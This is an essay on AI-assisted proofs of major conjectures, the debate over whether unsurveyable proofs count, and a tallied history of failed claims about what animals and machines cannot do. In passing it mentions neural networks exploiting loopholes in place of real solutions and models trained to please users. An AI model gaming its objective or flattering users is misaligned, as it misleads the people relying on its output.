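In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. That was a reasonable account of the field. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams. Even in November, the forecast on Metaculus was 2035.

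On November 20 Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's model. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation for the missing paper, which was that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Volunteers checked the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Alpöge used an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The code compiled, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted every step. Two of those programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein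 checked all 175,187 files himself and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge did much more than prompt Claude. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He expected one of Claude's suggestions to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline begins with one of OpenAI's October results, and the proof draws on decades of human work in number theory.

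Two weeks later, in six papers dated December 4, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and the conjecture was about its four-dimensional counterpart. It was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to explain the difference between a continuous match and a smooth one. The function is smooth and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous, but the inverse is not smooth at zero because its graph is vertical there. To show that a sphere is "exotic", a mathematician has to rule out every smooth match, since another match might be smooth even if one is not.

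The model did this in two ways. One uses a tool that Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had developed for such problems. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison is delighted but notes that this route has no Lean proof yet, and jokes that it may therefore be nonsense. The other route counts mathematical objects called monopoles, and Lean has verified it for one exotic sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but Lean has not checked that claim.

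### Whether someone has to understand a proof

No person has read 17 million lines of Lean. In a Fortune (2026) article about an earlier AI proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain". Someone who has done that can work the result out again from the idea behind it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying after the Riemann announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

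In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible. Their best argument does not depend on doubting Lean. Mathematicians value proof because it lets them believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a reader can go through the steps alone and see why the theorem must be true. With the Riemann proof, the reader instead has to trust the checking programs, the computers and the people who ran them. The reader then knows that the hypothesis is true, but only by relying on others, as most people do for the mass of an electron.

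This argument is much older than language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases that nobody could have worked through by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can take it in and check it. He wrote that anyone who accepted the four-color theorem was letting a kind of experiment into mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede therefore did not invent their standard to avoid giving a machine credit.

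Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, and that a new way of checking does not change what a proof is. Most mathematicians came to accept the four-color theorem. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* describes their response to such challenges as a move toward the standards of natural science, which accepts well-designed experiments as well as arguments.

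Teller's reply shows that an unreadable proof can establish a theorem, but mathematicians also want ideas from a proof. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value. For example, Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem was flawed, but Appel and Haken used its central idea a century later.

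Tao defends a similar view but does not deny that a checked proof is a proof. In his July 2026 lecture, four months before the Riemann announcement, he warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. He argues that solving a problem is only the first of several stages. Someone then has to verify the solution, explain it clearly, and get other mathematicians to absorb it. Finally, the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

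These goals used to advance together, because a person who solved a hard problem usually understood the solution and could teach it. With AI, a problem can be solved without anyone understanding the solution. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can understand them, and suggests that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert talk about it. He would call a proof that no human can explain "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it.

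He thinks even well-written AI proofs may be hard to learn from. People writing up a proof tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so the reader knows where to slow down. AI-written proofs often devote pages to trivial steps and cover the interesting ones too briefly.

Intelligibility is a difficult standard to apply. An essay in Boston Review notes that philosophers who study mathematical understanding do not agree on what it is. The standard is also hard to apply to long human proofs. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages, and hardly anyone has checked it all. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often rely on one another's work, and could answer that somebody understood each part of that proof.

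A readable argument can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague of Alessandro Masullo posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 false statements and one step that assumes something equivalent to the hypothesis.

"Empty triumph" is too harsh for a proof that settles so much. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". All of those now hold without the "if". But De Toffoli and Duede are right that something was missing in November, and mathematicians began to supply it. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to make the proof about 58 times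 shorter. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models, though it leaves thirteen steps unproved.

Their standard does not exclude machines. A language model has already written a proof of less than a page that a mathematician can read and explain to a colleague, and such a proof is intelligible whether a person or a machine found it.

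## Why so many of the claims failed

The claim that only humans make tools was always false, but it took close observation to show this. Chimpanzees at Gombe were presumably making tools to fish for termites long before Jane Goodall arrived in 1960 and watched them do it. Claims about machines can also start out true and become false when engineers build better machines. Hubert Dreyfus wrote correctly in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, but by 1967 a program could beat him.

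Many of the claims about AI failed because machines improved. But researchers also misjudged machines that already existed, often for the same reasons others had misjudged animals.

### Failed tests with other causes

A subject can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a language model's failure always shows a missing ability. They think AI researchers are especially prone to this mistake, because researchers are quick to explain away a model's successes but seldom look for other explanations of its failures. They describe three things that can hide an ability.

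A test may require a skill other than the one it is meant to measure. After Taylor Webb's team reported that GPT-3 was good at analogies, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tried some of the problems with a shuffled alphabet. In the normal alphabet, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along. The models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new version also required counting positions, which models at the time did badly without a programming tool. People have to count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

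A model may also have too little computation available before it has to answer, like a student who can solve a problem on paper but not in their head. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 solved 18 percent of a set of arithmetic word problems, but 79 percent when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Jonas Geiping and colleagues found a similar effect without any written reasoning, using a model that could process a sentence for a varying number of rounds before answering. One sentence, much like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, described someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favored "jars", but with more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

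Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another, just as a bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock addition, where five hours after nine is two. The network first memorized its training examples and then developed a general method. It still got many new sums wrong because the memorized answers interfered, and its score rose only after further training removed them.

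Animals fail tests for similar reasons; the gibbons failed because of their hooked fingers. But a defender can find fault with almost any test, so these explanations need checking. If an obstacle caused the failure, removing it should end the failure. This happened when Beck raised the gibbons' strings and when Lampinen gave language models a few examples. But models still went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi after researchers let them answer in installments. Nim's poor teaching is not a good explanation for his failure either, because films of other signing apes showed the same prompting.

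### Unfamiliar methods

Even when a model does as well as people, critics may dismiss its ability because it works differently. Millière and Rathkopf call this *mechanistic chauvinism*, and they illustrate it with addition. A program that had only stored the answers to a list of sums could not really add, because it would fail on any other sum. But a program that gets new sums right can add, even if no person has ever used its method. Similarly, birds can solve problems even though they have no neocortex.

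Millière and Rathkopf also object to definitions that specify what a thinker is made of. If an ability requires neurons by definition, no computer can have it, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The method still matters because it affects where an ability will fail. Networks that recognized objects by their texture failed on slightly altered photographs, and Deep Blue's hardware could play only chess. A critic who points to a strange method should therefore look for the failures it would cause. The method also matters to anyone who wants to use a machine to explain the human mind. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties, either of which a system can have without the other. A *human-level* system scores as well as people, and a *human-like* system makes the same kinds of mistakes as people and is unsure about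 the same things.

### Comparison with an idealized human

The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, coined the word *anthropofabulation* for the mistake of defining an ability by what humans can do while exaggerating what humans can do. Animals then fail a standard that most people do not meet either.

Buckner's main example is the dispute over theory of mind. Chimpanzees competing for food take account of what a rival can see. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli replied that a real theory of mind requires reasoning about mental states across very different situations. But Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on such reasoning in most everyday dealings with one another. Similarly, some critics deny that animals have episodic memory because nobody has shown that they mentally replay past events. Yet people largely reconstruct their memories, and they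 sometimes feel they remember things that never happened.

Buckner accepts that scientists may study exceptional human abilities, but he objects to treating these as the only genuine form of an ability. He recommends a rule he finds in David Hume, who complained in 1739 that philosophers explained the mind by reasoning too refined even for "children and the common people in our own species". Under this rule, the standard should be one that ordinary people meet, and the comparison should be fair. Comparisons are often unfair. The primatologist Christophe Boesch found that experimenters usually compared captive chimpanzees with free-living humans. The children worked with a member of their own species, sometimes with a parent nearby, while the chimpanzees had to deal with another species. In 2008 Bulloch and colleagues reported that their chimpanzees, possibly because they had more experience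 with people, passed some of the tests that Povinelli's chimpanzees had failed in 1996.

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) makes the same argument about neural networks. Critics complained that networks need too much data, can be fooled by tiny changes to an image, make decisions nobody can explain, and exploit loopholes instead of learning real solutions. Buckner replies that people have much the same faults.

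This argument is convincing about explanations, since people often invent reasons for what they did, but less convincing about data. The standard collection for training networks to label photographs has 14 million images, all labeled by hand. Buckner argues that people also learn from more examples than common sense suggests, and a toddler does see a single toy from many angles, but nobody labels millions of objects for a toddler. This difference in training is probably real, though it concerns how networks learn and not what they can do afterward.

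Some AI tests also score answers against an idealized standard. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine such tests, on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a model that answered like a typical person would have failed it. But the questions were mostly matters of judgment, so the result is little evidence about tests in mathematics, where an answer can be wrong no matter how many people give it.

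### The AI effect

A defender can also save a claim by changing what it means. According to his *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler described this habit in about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People usually misquote it as a remark about *artificial* intelligence. Tesler meant that people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence cannot count anything a machine or an animal does as intelligent. Others later named this the AI effect.

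The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested for something similar in five studies with 5,111 people. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* that they got the idea from reactions to AlphaGo's victories, when people seemed defensive and soon turned to what AI still could not do.

Santoro and Monin listed ten traits they thought people shared with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten they thought were distinctively human. Several of the distinctive traits, including humor, morality and love, had been on Turing's list in 1950. In a survey, 200 people rated humans above AI on all 20 traits, but by much more on the distinctive ones.

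In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read that AI was improving gave the distinctive traits higher ratings. The effect remained in further experiments that tested other explanations, such as that participants were saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

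This differs from what Tesler described. After reading about AI, participants put more emphasis on other traits but did not rate logic or language as less essential, although the researchers had expected them to. The finding may help explain why people propose new markers when old ones fail, but it does not show that they deny machines credit for what they have done. The effect also need not be strong, because an experiment with 800 people can detect quite a small shift. Santoro and Monin did this work before ChatGPT appeared, and in a summary for SPSP, a society of psychologists, they wonder whether people who use such tools constantly still react this way.

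Art provides more direct evidence that people sometimes deny machines credit. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found that people judged the same artwork less creative when it was labeled as made by AI. The bias was stronger among people who believed only humans are creative. But people do not always protect the special status of humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when an AI seemed to have social and emotional skills, people came to see other people as less human.

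### When a stricter standard is fair

Some changes of definition are justified, though Tesler's remark can make any of them look like an excuse. A change is more likely to be justified if someone stated the stricter standard before the counterexample appeared, if there is a reason for the standard other than keeping animals or machines out, and if humans meet it.

The strict definition of von Economo neurons does well on all three. Von Economo gave it in 1925, it picks out a distinct type of cell, and humans have that type. The demand for harder tests than the Winograd sentences also does well. Warnings that tricks might solve the Winograd sentences go back to 2011, researchers later found specific giveaways, and people can easily read a long document and answer questions about it. The demand that a proof be intelligible does nearly as well, although some long human proofs barely meet it.

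Owen had less justification when he decided in 1862 that only the part of the brain behind the cerebellum counted. His earlier lecture gave him some support, but he had no good reason to think that a ridge mattered there and not slightly further forward. Penn and Povinelli's standard for theory of mind may well pick out something important about humans, but people seldom meet it if Buckner is right.

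Changing a standard after a machine has met it is the easiest fault to forgive, because people can learn from a counterexample. Hofstadter decided that chess does not require thought only after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, but by then he had seen a machine play superbly by searching. A standard that most people fail is harder to excuse as a marker of human uniqueness, because such a marker has to be present in all normal humans. A claim about the limits of AI, such as that it will never match the best mathematicians, can fairly use a standard that only some humans meet, as long as the critic says so.

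### Too much credit

People have made the opposite mistake, overestimating animals' minds, for just as long. George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, filled his 1882 book *Animal Intelligence* with stories, including one about foxes that sought revenge after a failed hunt. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan responded to such excesses with a rule, now called *Morgan's canon*, against explaining an action by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it equally well.

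The horse Clever Hans soon showed why such caution was necessary. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, a commission of 13 experts found no trickery. The commission was right, because his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed Hans could do arithmetic.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with a method that did not depend on anyone's honesty. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes his description. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When Pfungst repeated each test with people present who knew the answer, Hans got 29 right. Hans had been watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the correct number of taps.

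Morgan's canon can mean that scientists should assume the simpler explanation until someone disproves it, or only that they should withhold judgment until an experiment distinguishes between the explanations. Buckner prefers the weaker reading. Curry argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that many researchers have misread the canon as a ban on explaining behavior by mental states. Buckner considers the canon compatible with Hume's rule, because the rule helps scientists choose a fair standard and the canon helps them judge whether an animal has met it.

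Behaviorism did come close to such a ban. In 1913 John Watson urged psychologists to stop referring to consciousness and study only what they could observe. B. F. Skinner's 1938 book described dozens of careful experiments, mostly on rats pressing levers. He expected rats and people to differ mainly in complexity and speech. These methods ruled out tales of vengeful foxes, but they also made psychologists more likely to overlook abilities that animals do have, because a rat that can only press a lever has little chance to show that it can plan.

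AI researchers had their own early lesson in 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for key words and rearranged the user's sentence into a reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy," it might ask, "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy?" Some people still thought it understood them. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The tendency to see a human mind behind such simple output is now called the *ELIZA effect*.

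Even careful testers can misjudge a language model, because its training text may include the test's questions and answers. Researchers call such a test *contaminated*. As with Clever Hans, the subject gets the answer in a way the tester has overlooked. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The strongest models scored about the same on both sets.

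Skeptics were right about Hans, about Nim's grammar and about GPT-3.5's first scores on false-belief tests. In each case they found another explanation for the success and tested it.

### How far machines resemble animals

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long argued in Asterisk that research on language models was repeating the history of research on animals. Researchers remembered ELIZA and earlier periods of hype, much as the behaviorists remembered Romanes and Clever Hans, and some tried to avoid being fooled by insisting that a language model "just" predicts the next word. Long replied that this was true of both GPT-2 and GPT-4, so it could not explain why GPT-4 could do so much more. He also criticized skeptics who refused on principle to look at what language models wrote, because nothing a model did could then change their minds.

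The comparison with animals explains well how researchers go wrong, but it is a weaker reason to expect machines to have human-like minds. Chimpanzees and humans have common ancestors, so when they behave alike, the cause is often the same. Language models share no ancestors with us, as Long admits. Unlike apes, they have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Companies also train them to please users, which Long thinks may make the Clever Hans effect stronger than it is with animals.

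Machines are easier to study than animals in one respect, though, because researchers can look inside a network and change what they find. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then recommended the tower to tourists visiting Italy, but still placed other Paris landmarks in Paris. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from a board game and found that it had developed an internal record of the positions on the board.

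Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can also find patterns inside a network that have little effect on its behavior. The best check is to change the pattern and see whether the behavior changes too, as Meng's team did in its Eiffel Tower experiment.

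## What base rate the record supports

To estimate how often researchers' claims about the limits of animals and machines turn out to be false, someone has to list the claims and count the failures. Knowing the few familiar reasons why researchers misjudge animals and machines is not enough to estimate that rate.

### Twenty-seven claims

The table lists 27 well-known claims that something is unique to humans or impossible for machines, and the main kind of reason for each. Claims from *definition* depend on how someone defines a word such as "human" or "meaning". Claims from *observation* generalize from the animals, machines or people their proponents have seen. Claims from *design* hold that a machine built in a certain way cannot produce a certain result. Claims from a *theorem* rely on a mathematical proof.

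| Date | Proponent | Claim | Reason | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1637 | Descartes | No animal can converse | Observation | Still standing |
| 1637 | Descartes | No machine can answer whatever people say to it | Design | Refuted, 2022 |
| 1637 | Descartes | No machine can act well in every situation | Design | Still standing |
| 1778 | Franklin | Only humans make tools | Definition | Refuted, 1960 |
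| 1843 | Lovelace, as later critics read her | No machine can originate anything | Design | Refuted by 2026 |
| 1857 | Owen | Only human brains have three structures | Observation | Refuted, 1861 |
| 1950 | Turing's critics | No machine can learn from experience | Observation | Refuted, 1959 |
| 1950 | Turing's critics | No machine can fall in love or enjoy strawberries | Observation | Still standing |
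| 1960s | Speech scientists | Only humans hear a sharp boundary between "b" and "p" | Observation | Refuted, 1975 |
| 1961 | Lucas | No machine is a complete model of a mind | Theorem | Still standing |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | No program can play strong chess without focusing as people do | Design | Refuted, 1997 |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert | A single-layer perceptron cannot tell whether a drawing is all in one piece | Theorem | Still standing |
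| 1969 | Minsky and Papert | Adding layers to perceptrons will lead nowhere | Design | Refuted, 1985 |
| 1972 | Dreyfus | Hand-written rules cannot give a machine common sense | Design | Still standing |
| 1979 | Hofstadter | No program that can only play chess will beat everyone | Observation | Refuted, 1997 |
| 1983 | Tulving | Only humans remember particular past events | Observation | Narrowed, 1998 |
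| 1988 | Fodor and Pylyshyn, as many read them | Neural networks cannot combine words systematically | Design | Refuted, 2023 |
| 1990s | Tomasello | Only humans have cumulative culture | Observation | Narrowed, 2024 |
| 1990s | Povinelli | Only humans have a theory of mind | Observation | Redefined after 2000 |
| 2002 | Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch | Only humans use recursion to communicate | Observation | Still standing |
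| 2002 | Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch | No general learning method can acquire a language from examples | Design | Narrowed by 2022 |
| 2008 | Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli | Only humans reason about relations between relations | Observation | Still standing |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller | A system trained only on text cannot learn meaning | Definition | Still standing |
| 2022 | LeCun | A model trained on text will never learn that objects move with a table | Design | Refuted, 2023 |
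| 2023 | Merrill and Sabharwal | A transformer cannot track five shuffled cups through a list of any length in one pass | Theorem | Still standing |
| 2023 | Chomsky | Programs like ChatGPT cannot explain English syntax | Design | Refuted, 2025 |
| 2025 | Bryant, Mars and colleagues | Only human brains have certain patterns of wiring | Observation | Still standing |

Of the 27 claims, 12 are false as stated, and defenders have narrowed or redefined another 4. Together, these 16 failures make up 59 percent of the claims. The failure rate varies widely with the kind of reason behind the claim: 8 of the 10 claims based on design failed, 7 of the 12 based on observation, 1 of the 2 based on definition and none of the 3 based on theorems.

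Someone else could draw up the table differently. Turing's list alone could fill a dozen rows. If Newman is right about Descartes, the claim about conversation still stands. Lucas's claim stands only because nothing could refute it, and most philosophers reject his argument.

The overall rate also helps little in judging a new claim that AI cannot do some task. A closer comparison is the 12 claims from observation or design about what machines can do, leaving out the one about love and strawberries because it concerns feelings. Ten of these 12 (83 percent) failed. The two that have not failed are Descartes's claim about acting well in every situation and Dreyfus's about hand-written rules.

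### Why the count favors failure

Waiting can't confirm that something will never happen, but one good counterexample can refute the claim, so the number of failures on a list of such claims can only rise as the list gets older. In 2000, Descartes's claim about conversation would have been listed as not yet failed after 363 years, and it failed 22 years later. Theorems are the exception, because a proof can settle what a certain kind of machine will never do.

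People also remember famous failures. A confident "never" followed by an embarrassing machine makes a good story, while a claim that nobody has contradicted gives a historian little to write about. This can distort a count badly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone collects 20 old claims, of which 17 failed and 3 survived. The failure rate looks like 85 percent. If failures were three times as likely as survivals to get into the collection, the 17 have to be divided by three before the comparison is fair:

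(17 ÷ 3) ÷ (17 ÷ 3 + 3) = 5.67 ÷ 8.67 ≈ 65 percent

If failures were ten times as likely as survivals to be recorded, the same collection would imply a failure rate of about 36 percent. Nobody knows the real factor. If it were three, the 10 failures and 2 survivals in the table would imply a failure rate of 63 percent instead of 83.

A list of famous claims leaves out many others, as recent research shows. For *LLLMs* (2025), Kostikova, Wang and colleagues searched almost 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 for work on the limitations of large language models. They kept the 64,110 papers that contained certain keywords, then had a language model rate how much each abstract discussed limitations, which left 14,648. By early 2025, over 30 percent of papers about language models discussed their limitations, most often in reasoning.

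Few of these papers are mainly about limits. The team rated a sample of 445 by hand and found that 277 mentioned a limitation, 169 of them only briefly, for example to justify a new method, while 46 made limitations a major focus. Most of the papers presumably also describe only what models got wrong at the time, not what they can never do. But if only one in a hundred of the 14,648 papers makes a ceiling claim, that is about 146 claims, more than five times as many as the table holds.

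Nobody has tracked what happened to all the lesser-known weaknesses reported in AI, and counting them could raise or lower the base rate. Some will probably last. Others disappeared with the next model, and hardly anyone remembers that a researcher once thought them permanent. A list of famous claims may therefore leave out claims that failed quickly as well as claims that held up.

### The pessimistic induction

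Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a very similar inference, the pessimistic induction, which concludes that today's theories will fail because past ones did. The usual examples are phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought explained burning, and caloric, a fluid physicists thought explained heat. Larry Laudan wrote in 1981 that for every successful old theory we still accept, one could find half a dozen about things we no longer believe exist. Taken literally, this ratio gives a successful theory a one in seven chance of being true.

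In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004), Magnus and Callender build on work by Peter Lewis to argue that this inference rests on a common mistake about probability. Their example is a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If only 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 2 percent chance of being ill, even though illness seems almost certain. That chance depends on how common the disease is among the people who take the test.

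For theories, success corresponds to the positive test. If most successful theories of the past were false, the reason may be that success is a poor sign of truth, or that true theories were rare then. If true theories are more common now, success today could be good evidence of truth, even if Laudan counted correctly.

Turing's critics seldom gave reasons for their claims about what machines could never do. If today's critics know more and argue more carefully, the old failure rate is too high for them. But they also face machines that improve much faster, which could make it too low.

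In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi objects to Laudan's sample. Laudan chose its 12 examples to make a point, and Ludwig Fahrbach found that scientists abandoned all of them more than 100 years ago, during the first 5 percent of all scientific work. Mizrahi instead searched two science dictionaries and a companion to the history of science, and picked 40 of the 1,046 results at random. Scientists still accept 32 of these, have abandoned 3 and are debating 5.

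That sample probably errs in the opposite direction. A physics dictionary mainly explains what physicists now believe, so it has more entries on electrons than on discarded fluids. Several of the accepted items, such as atoms, ions and molecules, would also have to be accepted or rejected together. Still, Mizrahi is right that a hand-picked list cannot support a general rate. Laudan's remark implies that about 86 percent of successful theories failed, while 8 percent of the posits in Mizrahi's sample did. As *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* explains, projecting from past theories to present ones requires a random sample whose members resemble the present ones in the relevant ways. A list of famous ceiling claims is not random, and its members differ greatly from one another.

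Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could draw a proper sample, since there is no neutral way to count theories. They ask, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. They recommend replacing what they call *wholesale* arguments, about science in general, with *retail* ones, about particular claims. To find out whether atoms exist, we should look at the experiments on atoms rather than how often science has been right. This is also good advice for ceiling claims when a critic offers a specific reason that others can check, because a base rate is most useful when there is little other evidence.

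### Whether animals belong in the count

Ten of the 27 claims compare humans only with other animals, and there is a strong case for leaving them out when the question is about AI. Chimpanzees had not changed when Goodall refuted Franklin's definition, but chess programs had improved enormously by the time one proved Dreyfus wrong. The animal cases therefore show how badly people had observed something that stayed the same, and can't be used to predict how fast a machine will improve.

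The case for keeping them is that the same people, or people with the same habits, made both kinds of claim. They mistook failure on a badly designed test for a missing ability, or judged others by a standard that most humans fail. People can make these errors whether or not the subject changes. Some failed claims about machines were also false, or very nearly false, when people made them. For example, early tests that showed language models doing worse than people on nested sentences underestimated models that already existed.

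Leaving out the animals hardly changes the overall failure rate, because 6 of the 10 claims about animals failed and 10 of the 17 about machines did. But defenders narrowed or redefined three of the six failed animal claims, whereas nine of the ten failed machine claims were simply false. A person who retreats from "only humans have culture that accumulates" to "only humans have culture that accumulates without limit" can hold the new position for a long time, because the abilities of animals such as pigeons will not improve. A similar retreat is less safe with machines because their abilities do improve.

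So it makes sense to use the animal cases only to estimate how often people wrongly deny an ability to something they can already test. The history of machines is the better guide for claims about future machines.

### Eventually and soon

A claim that AI will never do something can be false and still be a safe assumption for years. To separate whether claims fail from how soon they fail, we can count *claim-years*, with each claim adding one for every year it stands. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a set of claims stood for a total of 200 claim-years and that 10 of the claims failed, a rate of 5 percent a year. The chance that a given claim fails within five years is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Someone could expect most such claims to fail eventually and still give three-to-one odds that a particular one will last another five years.

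The table gives a similar figure. Nine of its 12 claims about what machines can do date from 1950 or later. They stood for a combined total of roughly 187 years, and eight of them failed. That is a failure rate of about 4 percent per claim per year, or 20 percent in five years.

This calculation assumes that claims fail at a steady rate, but they have not. Adding Descartes's two claims and Lovelace's would bring the rate below 1 percent a year, because for centuries nobody was building a machine that could test them. Hofstadter's prediction lasted 18 years, while Chomsky's lasted two years and LeCun's about one. The last two exaggerate the change because they are famous partly for failing so fast, but elapsed time clearly matters less than how much effort engineers are putting into a problem.

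### Forecasts of early success

People have also long predicted that machines would succeed sooner than they did. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted with Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a coauthor of the 1985 backpropagation paper, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, neural networks would do better. Hospitals use such networks to help read scans, but they still train and employ radiologists.

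Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an online list, has 44 statements by 30 people. Six are by Elon Musk, who promised a coast-to-coast autonomous drive for 2017 and a million robotaxis for 2020. Marvin Minsky appears twice, though Keenable notes that he disputed a magazine quote attributed to him.

By Keenable's count, 42 of the 44 misses were too optimistic, and the two exceptions are doubtful. One is Dreyfus's claim about chess, but he was describing the programs of his day. The other is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's prediction that the deep-learning era would end by 2020, but he actually predicted that newspapers would be running stories about its end by then.

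This does not mean that skeptics are nearly always right, because the list includes only statements with a deadline, and someone who says that machines will *never* do something has no deadline to miss. The list therefore overrepresents failed optimism, just as a list of broken "nevers" overrepresents failed pessimism. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it checked had overestimated progress, but it also notes that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to be those who expect the most. One of them gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI published a model's proof for one the following September, so the forecast was much closer than those that allowed decades.

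Brooks offers a fairer test, because on January 1, 2018, he published a set of predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel and promised to score them every January until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that they held up "pretty well" but were overall a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had found them very pessimistic. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He also predicted that no robot would be helping elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. By mid-2026 he knew of no reliable demonstration of a robot helping with even one such task.

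Brooks scores some of his own predictions generously. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would appear between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling this, although they are a form of deep learning. He also doesn't count Waymo's cars as driverless, because a remote worker can tell one to ignore a dead traffic light. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he relaxes this standard for the 50-city forecast, which still looks likely to prove correct. Nineteen of his predictions remain open, including five that something will not happen before 2050.

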